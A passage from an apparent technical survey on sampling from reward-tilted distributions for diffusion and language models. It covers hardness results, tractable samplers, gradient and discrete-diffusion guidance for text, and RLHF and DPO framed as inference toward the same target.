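Two patterns put 3 and 8 in one group and 5 and 6 in the other, so their difference and reward are both 0. The next best patterns have a difference of 4 and a reward of −144, so tilting makes each of them e¹⁴⁴ times less likely than an equal split. Almost every sample from p* is therefore an equal split. The list (3, 5, 6, 10) has no equal split, so the sampler would return the closest one, 13 against 11, and adding up the groups would show that they are unequal.

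The argument works for any list. An unequal split has a difference of at least 1, so its weight is at most e^(−(d+5)), and all the unequal splits together weigh less than 0.01. Equal splits have weight 1 and come in pairs, because swapping the two groups gives another equal split. If any exist, they have at least 200/201 of the probability under p*. Rounding each coordinate of a sample to +1 or −1 would then give an equal split at least 90% of the time, even if the sampler had a Wasserstein error of 1/4. PARTITION is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time sampler would yield fast randomised algorithms for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists think this is impossible.

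Rejection sampling works well for a single measurement if the measured value is typical of the base model. But the PARTITION reward requires a difference of exactly zero, which may occur in only two of the 2^d patterns.

The theorem's hard rewards have exponentially large coefficients, because PARTITION is hard only when its numbers can be exponentially large. When the numbers are small, an algorithm can keep track of which sums are reachable, and for (3, 5, 6, 8) there are at most 23. The theorem therefore does not rule out a sampling algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the magnitude of the coefficients. Such an algorithm would be fast for any rank-one reward of moderate steepness. Moitra and colleagues think it is unlikely to exist but leave the question open.

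Another of their results, which uses the MAX-CUT problem, has no such gap. The problem is to divide the nodes of a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. The base is uniform over lists of zeros and ones, and the reward is (d + 100) times the sum of (x_u − x_v)² over all linked nodes u and v. The coefficients are moderate, but p* still concentrates on the best divisions, which are NP-hard to find. This reward curves upwards and its rank grows with the network, whereas the PARTITION reward curves downwards.

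### Splitting the measurement noise

Sampling is easy for some quadratic rewards that curve downwards. If the reward curves strongly in every direction, p* has a single peak and Langevin dynamics converges quickly. If the reward is very weak, p* is close to p. Bruna and Han's tilted transport method makes it possible to sample efficiently for more of the rewards between these extremes.

Suppose the measurement noise has variance greater than s in every direction. We can then split it into two separate noises. The first has variance s and is added to the clean sample, giving an ordinary noisy sample x_s = x_0 + √s z. The second is the remainder, which is added to the measurement of x_s. Once x_s is known, the measurement provides no further information about x_0, so the sampler can first draw x_s given the measurement and then run the ordinary diffusion sampler down from noise level s, without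 guidance.

x_s must still be drawn from a tilted distribution, but this one is easier to sample because its base is smoother and its measurement more precise. If the noise is equal in all directions, s can account for all of it, and x_s is just the measurement. For the Ising model with reward −½xᵀQx, the easier distribution is strongly log-concave as long as the largest and smallest eigenvalues of Q differ by less than 1. This bound matches the predicted limit for efficient algorithms.

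### Mixtures of linear tilts

Moitra and colleagues also give a fast sampler for quadratic rewards that curve upwards along only a few directions. Such rewards favour outputs far from the centre and can steer a model towards rare or novel ones. Write the reward as ½‖Lx‖², where the matrix L has k rows. The sampler relies on the Hubbard–Stratonovich transform, an identity from physics that holds for any number u:

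exp(u²/2) = E[exp(uz)], with z drawn from N(0,1).

Applying it to each coordinate of Lx gives

exp(½‖Lx‖²) = E[exp(⟨Lᵀz, x⟩)], with z drawn from N(0,I).

Inside the average is the exponential of a linear reward. The tilted distribution is therefore a mixture of linear tilts, one for each z, with weights proportional to

exp(−‖z‖²/2) Z(z), where Z(z) = E_p[exp(⟨Lᵀz, x⟩)].

The algorithm has four steps:

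1. Lay a grid over the k-dimensional space of z.
2. Estimate Z(z) at each grid point.
3. Pick a grid point with probability proportional to its weight.
4. Draw x from the linear tilt with vector Lᵀz.

Estimating Z(z) directly could take exponentially many base samples, because a few rare outputs may dominate the average. The algorithm instead raises the linear tilt from zero to Lᵀz in small stages. Each ratio between successive values of Z is the average, under the current tilt, of a quantity no larger than e, so a moderate number of samples is enough to estimate it. Multiplying the ratios gives Z(z).

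With the base N(0,1) and the reward x²/4, L is 1/√2 and Z(z) is exp(z²/4). The weights are proportional to exp(−z²/4), so z follows N(0,2). Given z, the linearly tilted distribution is N(z/√2, 1). Averaging over z gives N(0,2), with variance 1 + 1 = 2, which matches the normalized product of exp(−x²/2) and exp(x²/4).

The running time is polynomial in the dimension, the radius and the size of L, but the grid makes it exponential in k. Alternating between drawing x given z and z given x would avoid the grid, but Moitra and colleagues show that this can get stuck. If the base has distant modes at u and −u and the reward grows with (u·x)², a positive z leads to an x near u, which makes the next z positive too.

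Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026), in *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment*, extend the idea to any reward f(Ax) in which A reduces x to k numbers and f is convex and not too steep. A one-dimensional case shows how it works. Let the base be N(0,1) and the reward 4|x|, so that p* has peaks at −4 and 4. The reward is the larger of 4x and −4x, so

exp(4|x|) ≤ exp(4x) + exp(−4x).

The right-hand side gives an equal mixture of two linear tilts, N(4,1) and N(−4,1). The sampler draws from this mixture and accepts each draw with probability equal to the left-hand side divided by the right-hand side, which is always at least one half. Accepted samples follow p* exactly. Because the sampler picks a peak at random for each draw, it never has to cross the gap between them.

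A general convex function needs more than two lines. The algorithm places tangent planes at closely spaced points, so that everywhere at least one plane is within 1 of f. If f changes by at most ℓ per unit of distance and Ax lies within R of the origin, the number of planes, M, is at most

(1 + 4ℓR)^k.

The sum of the exponentials of the planes, multiplied by e, is always at least exp(f). Each plane corresponds to a linear tilt, and the algorithm estimates the mixture weights in stages as before. It then accepts each draw with probability at least 1/(eM). The running time is polynomial in M, d and the other quantities. For ℓR = 10, the upper bound on M is 41 in one dimension, 1,681 in two and about 116 million in five.

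These theorems cover rewards such as the largest of a few linear measures of an image, but not preference networks, which are not convex and depend on many features at once.

### Moving samples instead of reweighting them

The exponential tilt comes from measuring closeness to the base by KL divergence. Moitra and colleagues ask what changes if one uses Wasserstein distance instead and maximises

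E_q[r] − c W²(q, p),

where W² is the smallest average squared distance that samples must move to turn p into q. The best q now has a simple description. Draw y from the base model and move it to the point x that maximises

r(x) − c‖x − y‖².

Each sample moves independently of the others, so there is no normalising constant. If the reward is concave, moving each sample is a concave maximisation problem, which standard methods solve quickly in any number of dimensions.

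Their one-dimensional example has the base ½N(−2, 0.49) + ½N(2, 0.49) and the reward −0.15(x − 2)². With a KL penalty and λ = 1, the right mode stays at 2 and its share of the probability rises from 50% to 89%. The left mode shifts from −2 to about −1.5 and its share falls to 11%. With a Wasserstein penalty and c = 0.15, every sample y moves to 1 + y/2. The modes move to 0 and 2, and each still has half of the probability but is half as wide as before.

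The new mode at 0 lies where the base density is only about 3% of its peak. A KL penalty would discourage putting mass there, but a Wasserstein penalty depends only on how far the mass moves. For images, the nearest high-reward point in pixel space may look unlike anything the base model would produce.

The PARTITION reward is concave, so the Wasserstein version is tractable if outputs may lie anywhere in the cube between −1 and 1. For the list (3, 5, 6, 8) and c = 1, the sign pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) moves to about (0.51, 0.18, 0.02, −0.31). The weighted sum is now almost zero, as the reward requires, but the result no longer assigns each number to a group, and the sampler is fast because it does not have to solve PARTITION.

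| Reward | KL penalty | Wasserstein penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Concave | Hard, even in one dimension, if coefficients can be exponentially large | Polynomial |
| Convex, few dimensions | Polynomial for a fixed number of dimensions | Polynomial for a fixed number of dimensions |
| Convex, many dimensions | Hard | Hard |

The last entry covers a version that limits the Wasserstein distance instead of penalizing it, and its proof again uses MAX-CUT. In low dimensions, the Wasserstein method searches a grid for the best place to move each sample, so the reward does not have to be convex.

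### Weaker guarantees

Another way around the hardness results is to keep p* as the ideal but prove a weaker guarantee. *Efficient Approximate Posterior Sampling with Annealed Langevin Monte Carlo* (Parulekar, Rout et al., 2025) does this for smooth, concave rewards. The sampler first fits only the reward, without using the base model. It then takes Langevin steps towards p_t(x) exp(r(x)) while lowering the noise level t, and stops slightly before t reaches zero. The paper proves that in polynomial time the output distribution q is close in KL divergence to the tilt of a slightly noisy base, and close to p* itself in Fisher divergence, E_q‖∇ log(q/p*)‖².

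Fisher divergence compares scores, so it is barely sensitive to the modes' weights. In the earlier example with modes near −4 and 4, a distribution with equal weights instead of 27% and 73% has a Fisher divergence from p* of only about 0.0002. The KL guarantee is meant to control the weights, and Parulekar and colleagues show that it does for mixtures of normal distributions.

In *ReGuidance*, Karan, Shah and Chen (2025) aim for a single output that is both realistic and high in reward, rather than samples from p*. ReGuidance improves an image reconstruction produced by another method. It runs the base model's deterministic sampler backwards from the reconstruction to find the starting noise that would have generated it, then runs a deterministic version of diffusion posterior sampling from that noise.

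Karan and colleagues prove two results about ReGuidance when the base distribution is a mixture of normal distributions. In the first, some coordinates are measured and the rest are hidden. ReGuidance corrects the measured coordinates and leaves the hidden ones almost unchanged. The second result covers a slightly modified version of the algorithm, for a base with two modes and a starting point that already fits the measurement. Under some conditions, the output still fits the measurement and is closer to the correct mode than the starting point was. If the measured direction is at 45 degrees to the line between the modes, the distance to the correct mode roughly halves when the measurement is very precise.

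The test used 100 ImageNet images with more than half of each image hidden. The table gives the reconstructions' perceptual distance from the originals and their CMMD, which measures how far a set of images is from realistic ones. Lower is better for both. DAPS and DDRM are two other reconstruction methods.

| Initial reconstruction | Perceptual distance, before and after | CMMD, before and after |
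|---|---|---|
| DAPS | 0.418, 0.376 | 1.103, 0.628 |
| DDRM | 0.426, 0.372 | 1.164, 0.616 |
| Diffusion posterior sampling | 0.393, 0.386 | 0.720, 1.107 |

ReGuidance improved both measures for DAPS and DDRM, but made the results of diffusion posterior sampling less realistic. Fresh noise weakens the effect because the result then depends less on the sampler's starting point. With fresh noise, the perceptual distance for DAPS rose to 0.470, worse than before ReGuidance. Neither theorem specifies how often each possible completion should appear, so the method does not guard against a lack of variety.

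### Image and protein models

A hardness theorem rules out a fast algorithm that works for every base model and every reward of a given kind, but a particular image or protein model may still be easy to tilt. Gupta and colleagues call their base distribution "not very 'nice'", and Xun and colleagues expect real images to be much better behaved. In a simplified version of the one-way-function example, a rough estimate of the answer is enough to make sampling easy, which fits their guarantee for locally log-concave distributions with a warm start.

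Sampling can become intractable only if the tilt is also strong, meaning that λ times the range of the reward is large. Rejection sampling accepts at least a fraction exp(−λ(r_max − r_min)) of its draws, so if the reward ranges over 1 unit and λ = 5, it needs at most about 148 draws per sample on average, whatever the reward and the dimension. Under a strong tilt, p* may concentrate on outputs that the base model almost never produces, as could happen in a search for proteins that bind unusually tightly to a new target. If a sampler fails to find such proteins, the algorithm may be poor or no fast algorithm may exist, and we cannot determine which from current theory.

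The theorems rule out a general guarantee, so a fast sampler that provably reaches p* has to rely on some property of the base model or the reward. Nobody has identified a property that is sufficient for such a proof and that real images and preference networks are known to have.

Errors in the learned score are a further obstacle. Both papers by Moitra and colleagues assume exact scores and describe the effect of errors as an open question. For the exact guided sampler, the tilted density at every noise level is at most exp(λ(r_max − r_min)) times the base density, so the mean squared error of the base score is larger under the tilted density by at most the same factor. This factor grows exponentially with λ and is 148 in the example above.

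*High-Dimensional Black-Box Optimization via Guidance Sampling of Diffusion Models* (2026) proves a bound of the same form for one kind of guided sampler, in which an exponential factor multiplies the base model's error. Errors in the guidance term add to this. The simple bound does not cover the Hubbard–Stratonovich and convex methods, because the linear-tilt sampler they depend on evaluates the base score at shifted points.

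## Text and other discrete outputs

Langevin dynamics and guided diffusion move a sample in small steps, which works for continuous values such as pixels and atomic coordinates. Text is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, the 2019 language model used in many of the experiments below, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A small step from "good" toward "great" doesn't land on another token, so log p(x) has no gradient with respect to x, and the base model has no score.

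The definition of the tilted distribution still holds, with a sum in place of the integral in Z. For an autoregressive language model, which generates one token at a time, p(x) is easy to compute as the product of the next-token probabilities. But for texts of 20 tokens, Z is a sum over about 10⁹⁴ sequences.

The first layer of a language model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and one can differentiate the rest of the network with respect to those numbers. The gradient depends on the network's output at inputs that correspond to no token. Suppose there are only two tokens, with embeddings −1 and 1. The functions 0 and 5(x² − 1) are equal at both tokens, so as unnormalized log-probabilities they define the same distribution, but their gradients at x = 1 are 0 and 10.

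### Langevin dynamics on relaxed text

Qin, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *COLD Decoding*, used such gradients anyway. Their method, COLD, represents each position by a vector of logits, one for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the language model receives the average of the embeddings weighted by these probabilities. COLD then runs Langevin dynamics on the whole soft sequence ỹ:

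E(ỹ) = −Σ λ_i f_i(ỹ), ỹ ← ỹ − η∇E(ỹ) + noise.

One of the functions f_i measures fluency by comparing the soft token at each position with the language model's prediction from the soft tokens before it. The others serve as the reward and favour, for example, given keywords or a good fit with the sentence that follows. COLD then converts the soft sequence to real tokens from left to right. At each position, it takes the language model's k most probable next tokens and picks the one with the highest logit in the soft sequence.

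A COLD run took 2,000 steps of size 0.1. Langevin dynamics would need a constant noise variance of 0.2, but COLD lowered its noise setting from 1 to 0.01, so each run ended as optimisation. Generating a sample with GPT-2 XL took 33.6 seconds. When the task was to write a sentence containing certain words, COLD included 94.5% of them, compared with 91.0% for NeuroLogic, a search method designed for this task. Human raters gave COLD's sentences 2.07 out of 3 for fluency and NeuroLogic's 2.53.

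MuCoLa, by Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov (2022), in *Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models*, runs the walk on embeddings instead of logits. After every step it replaces each vector by the nearest token embedding:

e ← Proj(e − η∇E(e) + √(2ηβ) z),

where β falls during the run. Without the projection, most of the low-energy results were garbled text. Embeddings also need much less memory. A version with logits ran out of memory beyond 20 tokens on the largest graphics card tested, while MuCoLa could handle 500.

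In MuCoLa, the user sets a threshold, such as toxicity below 0.01, instead of a fixed λ. The weight on the constraint grows while the text violates it and shrinks towards zero once the text complies. This is meant to produce text from the base model that meets the threshold.

In the main test, GPT-2 Large generated 25 continuations of 20 tokens for each of 10,000 prompts. MuCoLa reduced the chance that at least one of the 25 was toxic from 52% to 8.8%. Perplexity, which measures how unpredictable the text is to another language model, rose only from 25.5 to 29.9. But generation took 15 to 20 times as long as ordinary decoding, because each of up to 250 steps runs the network forwards and backwards over the whole sequence. Many 50-token outputs ended in repeated phrases, to which language models often assign unusually high probability.

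### Bias from the projection

Du, Amini and colleagues (2023), in *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation*, showed that both methods converge to the wrong distribution. The two-token vocabulary illustrates the problem with MuCoLa. If log p* rises by 1 per unit of distance, the token at 1 should be e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the token at −1. With β = 1, the projected walk gives a ratio of 10.4 at η = 2 and 4.6 at η = 0.5. As η shrinks, the ratio approaches e, or about 2.7, because the walk only has to pass the midpoint before the projection moves it to the other token. The gradient therefore acts over only half the distance between the tokens.

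Smaller steps also change the text less often. At η = 0.1, the walk leaves the less likely token on only 2.2% of its steps. On longer sequences from a two-token vocabulary, Du and colleagues found that MuCoLa comes close to the target for some step sizes but never reaches it. COLD, which treats the energy as a density over all vectors, ends up far from the target.

One remedy is to propose only real tokens. The sampler rates every possible replacement by the gain that the gradient predicts and by its distance from the current token, draws one at random using these ratings, and applies the Metropolis test. The test is exact because a language model gives log p(x) directly, whereas for diffusion models it required an integral of the score.

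Du and colleagues compared samplers on a version of GPT-2 trained on restaurant reviews, with a reward for mentioning a given type of food. Their best sampler succeeded in 99% of 140 reviews, with a perplexity of 5.2. MuCoLa succeeded in 58%, with a perplexity of 33.1. Without guidance, the success rate was 12% and the perplexity 5.1. The reviews were only 20 tokens long, but the comparison suggests that much of MuCoLa's loss of fluency came from sampling the wrong distribution.

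### Later gradient methods for text

Pynadath and Zhang (2025), in *Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing*, also work with discrete tokens instead of continuous stand-ins. Their method alternates between using the reward gradient to draw a replacement token for every position at once, without regard to fluency, and having the language model rewrite the text from left to right, with a penalty on tokens whose embeddings are far from those of the replacements. Because gradients don't have to pass back through text generation, the method is more than twice as fast as BOLT, an earlier method that uses continuous biases.

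For prompts that called for a positive continuation, a separate classifier rated the method's outputs 97.5% likely to be positive on average, compared with 89.9% for MuCoLa and 67.0% for COLD. Perplexity was 11.8, compared with 34.8 for MuCoLa and 15.9 for COLD. The rewriting step always takes the highest-scoring token and the method returns the best draft it has seen, so it produces controlled text but does not sample from p*.

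A 2026 method for mathematical reasoning goes further towards optimisation. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *∇-Reasoner*, let the language model draft a complete answer and then take gradient steps on its logits to reduce

−log p(x) − λ r(x).

This is −log p*(x) up to a constant, so without noise the steps move toward the most probable answer under p*. The sampler draws the first token from the improved logits, and if it differs from the original, the language model writes a new answer from there. The sampler keeps the new token only if the new answer has a higher reward, then moves on to the next token. The method improved accuracy on mathematical problems by 10 to 40% across several models and benchmarks, and needed up to 40% fewer model calls than methods such as best-of-n.

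### Probability ratios in place of the score

Discrete diffusion models avoid the relaxation because their noise changes the tokens directly. In masked diffusion, the most common kind for text, the noise masks tokens one by one until the whole sequence is masked. The model learns to reverse this process, so generation starts from a fully masked sequence and reveals tokens one by one.

The noise is a random process with jump rates. During a short time h, a sequence y turns into x with probability h Q_t(y → x), where x and y differ at a single position. To reverse the process, consider how often sequences make this jump. The flow from y to x is p_t(y) Q_t(y → x). Sending the same flow back requires the jump rate

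R_t(x → y) = Q_t(y → x) · p_t(y)/p_t(x).

For discrete outputs, the ratio p_t(y)/p_t(x) replaces the score. It compares the probability of x with that of a neighbour y, and the normalising constants cancel. In a continuous space, the logarithm of this ratio for two very close points is approximately the score times the step between them.

Guidance now follows from the noised tilted distribution. With a sum in place of the integral, the earlier derivation again gives p*_t(x) = p_t(x) exp(V_t(x))/Z. The noise process is the same for p and p*, so only the ratio changes:

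p*_t(y)/p*_t(x) = [p_t(y)/p_t(x)] · exp(V_t(y) − V_t(x)).

The tilted jump rate is therefore

R*_t(x → y) = R_t(x → y) · exp(V_t(y) − V_t(x)).

Uehara and colleagues derive the same formula using Doob's h-transform. With masked diffusion, the formula samples exactly from p*. Every run starts from the same fully masked sequence, so the initial value function bias cannot arise.

Suppose each sequence has two tokens from the vocabulary A and B, with ? marking a masked position. The base probabilities are 0.4 for AA, 0.1 for AB, 0.1 for BA and 0.4 for BB. If exp(λ r) is 6 for AB and 1 for the others, then Z is 1.5 and p* gives AB a probability of 0.6/1.5, or 40%.

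If the first token is A, the second is A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. The average of exp(λ r) is then 0.8 + 0.2 × 6 = 2, which is exp(V) for the state A?. For B? it is 1, and for ?? it is 1.5. Setting the rate at which each position loses its mask to 1 gives these jump rates:

| Jump | Base rate | exp(V after − V before) | Tilted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ?? to A? | 0.5 | 2/1.5 | 0.67 |
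| ?? to B? | 0.5 | 1/1.5 | 0.33 |
| A? to AA | 0.8 | 1/2 | 0.4 |
| A? to AB | 0.2 | 6/2 | 0.6 |

If the sampler unmasks the first position before the second, it reaches AB with probability 0.67 × 0.6, or 40%. The other order gives the same probability. A sampler that tilted only the last jump would reach AB only 30% of the time, because it would choose the first token without accounting for what could follow.

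### The cost of comparing neighbours

A sequence of L tokens from a vocabulary of K has about LK neighbours, which are sequences that differ from it in one token. Uehara and colleagues point out that this is far fewer than the K^L possible sequences, and that two changes at once can be ignored if the step is short enough. But with 128 tokens and GPT-2's vocabulary, there are still 6.4 million neighbours, and each needs its own soft value at every step.

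The usual shortcut represents each token as a list of K numbers, with a 1 for the token in use and 0 elsewhere, and treats the value network as a smooth function of these numbers. Then

V_t(y) − V_t(x) ≈ ∇V_t(x) · (y − x),

and a single backward pass estimates the difference for every neighbour. Hunter Nisonoff and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as a practical form of classifier guidance for discrete diffusion.

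In a continuous space, the approximation becomes exact as the steps shrink. In a discrete space, a shorter step makes a jump less likely but no smaller, and Uehara and colleagues note that the method has no formal guarantee. In the example, suppose a value network receives A followed by a blend of the mask and B, with a share u of B. It might return log 2 + u log 3 or log 2 + u² log 3. Both formulas give the correct values for A? and AB. At u = 0, the first has slope log 3, which gives the correct factor of 3. The second has slope zero, so the approximation would give B no extra weight. The quality of the guidance therefore depends on the network's values at blends that never occur in real sequences.

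### Reward-guided search in masked diffusion

A sampler can also evaluate a few promising neighbours and ignore the rest. TReASURe, the method of Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tree Reward-Aligned Search for TREASURE in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, keeps m partly masked sequences and reveals one token at a time. For each sequence it does the following:

1. Choose a masked position at random and run the base model once.
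2. Make a copy for each of the b most probable tokens at that position.
3. Fill the remaining masks in each copy with their most probable tokens, and evaluate the reward of the result.

The m copies with the highest rewards, across all the sequences, survive to the next round.

The first two steps address a problem specific to masked diffusion. Most positions stay masked in a short time step, so several draws from the same state are often identical. The third step avoids the noise of random completions. Yu and colleagues prove that the reward it uses is close to the average over random completions when the model is confident. If changing one token alters the reward by at most c, the error is at most c times the sum, over the masked positions, of one minus the highest token probability. With ten masked positions and a top probability of 0.9 at each, the error is at most c. However, the average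 in this theorem treats the positions as independent and is an expected reward rather than a soft value.

In the tests, a masked diffusion language model generated 20 continuations of 128 tokens for each of 15 prompts. The four rewards were scores from grammar, toxicity and sentiment classifiers, and low perplexity under GPT-2. Yu and colleagues raised toxicity to test control. The table gives results for four samples or four surviving sequences. Higher is better except for perplexity.

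| Method | Grammar | Toxicity | Sentiment | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unguided sample | 25.6 | 0.9 | 12.4 | 80.6 |
| Best-of-4 | 63.6 | 2.4 | 32.9 | 55.5 |
| Feynman–Kac steering | 66.6 | 1.6 | 36.3 | 56.4 |
| TReASURe | 84.2 | 93.3 | 98.9 | 9.2 |

The base model almost never wrote toxic text, so selecting among four finished outputs hardly helped, while TReASURe could increase the reward token by token. TReASURe also ran the base model fewer times, using 128 rounds instead of 1,000 denoising steps.

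The comparison leaves out the compute used to evaluate the reward. If each of four sequences branches five ways, TReASURe evaluates the reward about 2,500 times, whereas best-of-4 evaluates it four times. The table also measures success with the same rewards that guided the search. Kumar and colleagues warn that very low perplexity can indicate repetition, so a perplexity of 9.2 need not mean better writing. TReASURe returns the highest-reward sequence it finds and has no λ, so its output does not follow p*.

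### Soft values for autoregressive models

Most language models are autoregressive, and for them the tilted sampler takes a particularly simple form. Define the soft value of a prefix, meaning the prompt and the tokens so far, as

V(prefix) = log E[exp(λ r(x)) | prefix],

where the base model writes the rest. The tilted probability of the next token y is

p*(y | prefix) = p(y | prefix) · exp(V(prefix + y) − V(prefix)).

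This is Doob's h-transform with prefixes in place of noisy samples, and complete responses follow p* exactly. Wang, Yang and colleagues give the general version of this step for any sampler that works in stages.

*Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (*Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation*, 2026) considers a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the base model answers correctly with probability s from a given prefix, then

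exp(V) = 1 + (e^λ − 1)s.

Suppose the base model begins its answer with token A 90% of the time and token B 10% of the time, and its answer is correct in 10% of cases after A and 60% after B. At λ = 3, the tilted sampler chooses A 68% of the time and B 32%. If it also uses exact values for the rest of the answer, its accuracy rises from 15% to 78%. As λ grows, the probabilities of choosing A and B approach 60% and 40%, their shares among the base model's correct answers.

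The difficulty is finding s. Estimating it with ten trial completions for each of the 20 most probable tokens would take 200 completions to choose one token. FUDGE, which Kevin Yang and Dan Klein introduced in 2021, trains a classifier to predict from an unfinished text whether the finished one will have the desired property, and multiplies each token's probability by the prediction. In Du and colleagues' restaurant test, FUDGE kept the text fluent, with a perplexity of 5.6, but only 30% of its reviews mentioned the right food. With exact predictions, FUDGE would have sampled from the conditional distribution, so the classifier's errors on unfinished reviews are a likely cause of the low percentage.

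Controlled decoding, by Sidharth Mudgal and colleagues, extends the idea to general rewards. A small network learns to predict the final reward from a prefix, and the sampler multiplies each token's probability by the exponential of λ times the prediction. Because the network predicts the expected reward instead of the soft value, the responses do not follow p* exactly.

Simpler forms of steering are approximate by design. An exact sampler needs a separate adjustment for every token after every prefix, whereas the logit-bias method adds the same vector to the logits at every position. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) studies shifts to the hidden state just before the output layer, and notes that they cannot in general reproduce the tilted distribution. In GPT-2 XL this state has 1,600 numbers, too few to set 50,257 logits independently.

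*Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (2025) adds random noise to the same hidden state and tilts the noise distribution by importance sampling. The model then always takes the most probable token. The KL penalty therefore limits how far the noise moves from its original distribution, and the distribution of the resulting text can differ from the base model's p even when λ is zero.

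## Training a policy towards the same target

All the samplers so far keep the base model's weights fixed and repeat the work of tilting for every output. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of adapting language models to people's preferences, does that work once by changing the weights, and its ideal solution is the same tilted distribution.

### The objective of RLHF

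RLHF has two stages. Developers first train a reward on pairs of outputs that people have compared. They then adjust a copy of the base model, called the policy, to maximise

E_q[r(x)] − β KL(q‖p),

where q is the policy's output distribution. In each round, the policy generates outputs, the reward rates them, and an update makes the better ones more likely. With β = 1/λ, this is the penalised objective that p* maximises.

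Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) show in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that training needs the KL term even if the reward is perfect. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the output with the highest reward. A language model rewarded for inoffensive text would learn to repeat the most inoffensive sentence. Better exploration would not help, because the collapsed policy is the optimum. The paper lists studies of translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation in which training on reward alone made the text less fluent or less varied.

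If several outputs tie for the highest reward, any mixture of them is optimal, but *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that trained policies often settle on only a few. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that without a KL term, diversity kept falling throughout training. Adding the term preserved some diversity but lowered accuracy on the training tasks. The term is worthwhile when the base model is already capable, but it can hold back learning when the base model is weak.

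### Training as variational inference

Korbak and colleagues read the objective as Bayesian inference. Shift the reward so that it is never positive, and imagine a yes-or-no event O that has probability exp(λ r(x)) given the output x. By Bayes' rule, the distribution of outputs given that O happened is p*, and the overall probability of O is Z. For any policy q,

log Z = log E_q[p(x) exp(λ r(x)) / q(x)] ≥ λ E_q[r(x)] − KL(q‖p).

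The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. Its right-hand side is λ times the RLHF objective, and the gap between the two sides is KL(q‖p*). Training therefore fits q to the posterior p* by raising a lower bound on log Z. Statisticians call this variational inference. Markov chains and rejection sampling are the other main way to handle a posterior we can't sample from directly, and they correspond to steering a frozen model.

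This reading separates the choice of target from the method of reaching it. If a trained model behaves badly, either p* was the wrong target or q is a poor approximation to it. Developers can also choose other targets. For example, to ban swear words, they can set the probability of every text containing one to zero and rescale the rest.

Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for this problem. Generative distributional control, which minimises KL(p*‖q) instead of KL(q‖p*), gets comparable results and is not reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning without the KL term degenerates.

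They also mention a regularity that their account does not explain. Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic observed that the average reward during RLHF rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the base model. The tilted distributions themselves behave this way when λ is small. The mean reward then rises by about λ Var(r) and the divergence by about λ² Var(r)/2, so

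gain in reward ≈ √(2 Var(r) · KL).

When the base distribution is N(0,1) and the reward is x, the relation is exact for every λ. But this does not explain why a partly trained policy should stay near the same curve.

### Reading a reward off a policy

Solving the tilt formula for the reward gives

r(x) = (1/λ) [log(p*(x)/p(x)) + log Z].

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, puts the policy q in place of p*. Every policy then has an implied reward. Z is unknown, but the Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards, so Z cancels. The implied probability that people prefer A to B is

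1 / (1 + exp(−D/λ)), with D = log(q(A)/p(A)) − log(q(B)/p(B)).

DPO adjusts q until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. It needs no separate reward network and generates no outputs during training. For example, if the base model gives A and B probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, and the policy gives them 0.3 and 0.05, the ratios are 1.5 and 0.5, so D is log 3, or 1.10. At λ = 1, the policy implies that 75% of people prefer A. At λ = 10, it implies only 53%, because under a stronger tilt a smaller difference in reward produces the same D.

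A language model can compute q(x) exactly, but a diffusion model needs a lot of computation to do so. Diffusion-DPO, by Bram Wallace and colleagues, therefore compares how well the policy and the base model remove noise from each image.

The inversion is also useful for frozen models. *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) takes versions of a weaker flow model from before and after reward training, and uses the reward implied by the pair to steer a stronger model whose weights stay fixed.

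### Denoising steps as actions

For a diffusion model, developers can treat the noisy sample x_t as the state and the choice of the next sample x_s as the action. The only reward comes after the last denoising step.

Suppose the base sampler's step of length δ has variance g²δ, and the policy moves its mean by δc_t(x). The KL divergence between two normal distributions with equal variance is the squared distance between their means divided by twice the variance, which here is δ‖c_t‖²/(2g²). Adding up the steps gives the divergence between whole paths from the same starting noise:

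KL(paths) = E_q ∫ ‖c_t(x_t)‖²/(2g²) dt.

To find the best c_t, work backwards from the clean end, where the value is λ r. Suppose V_s is the most the policy can still achieve from noise level s, counting λ times the reward minus the remaining KL cost. One step earlier, the policy has to maximise

E_q[V_s(x_s)] − KL(q(x_s | x_t)‖p(x_s | x_t)).

This is the original problem with V_s as the reward, so its maximum is log E_p[exp(V_s(x_s)) | x_t]. That is the soft value V_t. Over a short step, V_s is nearly linear, so moving the mean by δc_t gains δ c_t·∇V_t and costs δ‖c_t‖²/(2g²). The difference is largest at

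c_t = g² ∇V_t.

The optimal policy therefore makes the same change to the drift as the exact guided sampler. Guidance has to estimate ∇V_t again at every step of every run, whereas training stores it in the weights, so one network call returns the base score plus ∇V_t.

The simplest check uses base N(0,1), reward x, λ = 1 and a_t = exp(−t/2). Here g is 1 and ∇V_t is exp(−t/2) at every x, so half the integral of ‖∇V_t‖² = exp(−t) from zero to infinity is 0.5, which equals KL(p*‖p).

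### Adjoint matching

The path-level KL compares paths that start from the same noise, so the policy cannot change how often each starting point occurs. If the output depends on the starting noise, training does not produce p*, an error called the initial value function bias. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues think this may be why the KL term has been rare in diffusion fine-tuning, although it is standard for language models, which have no starting noise.

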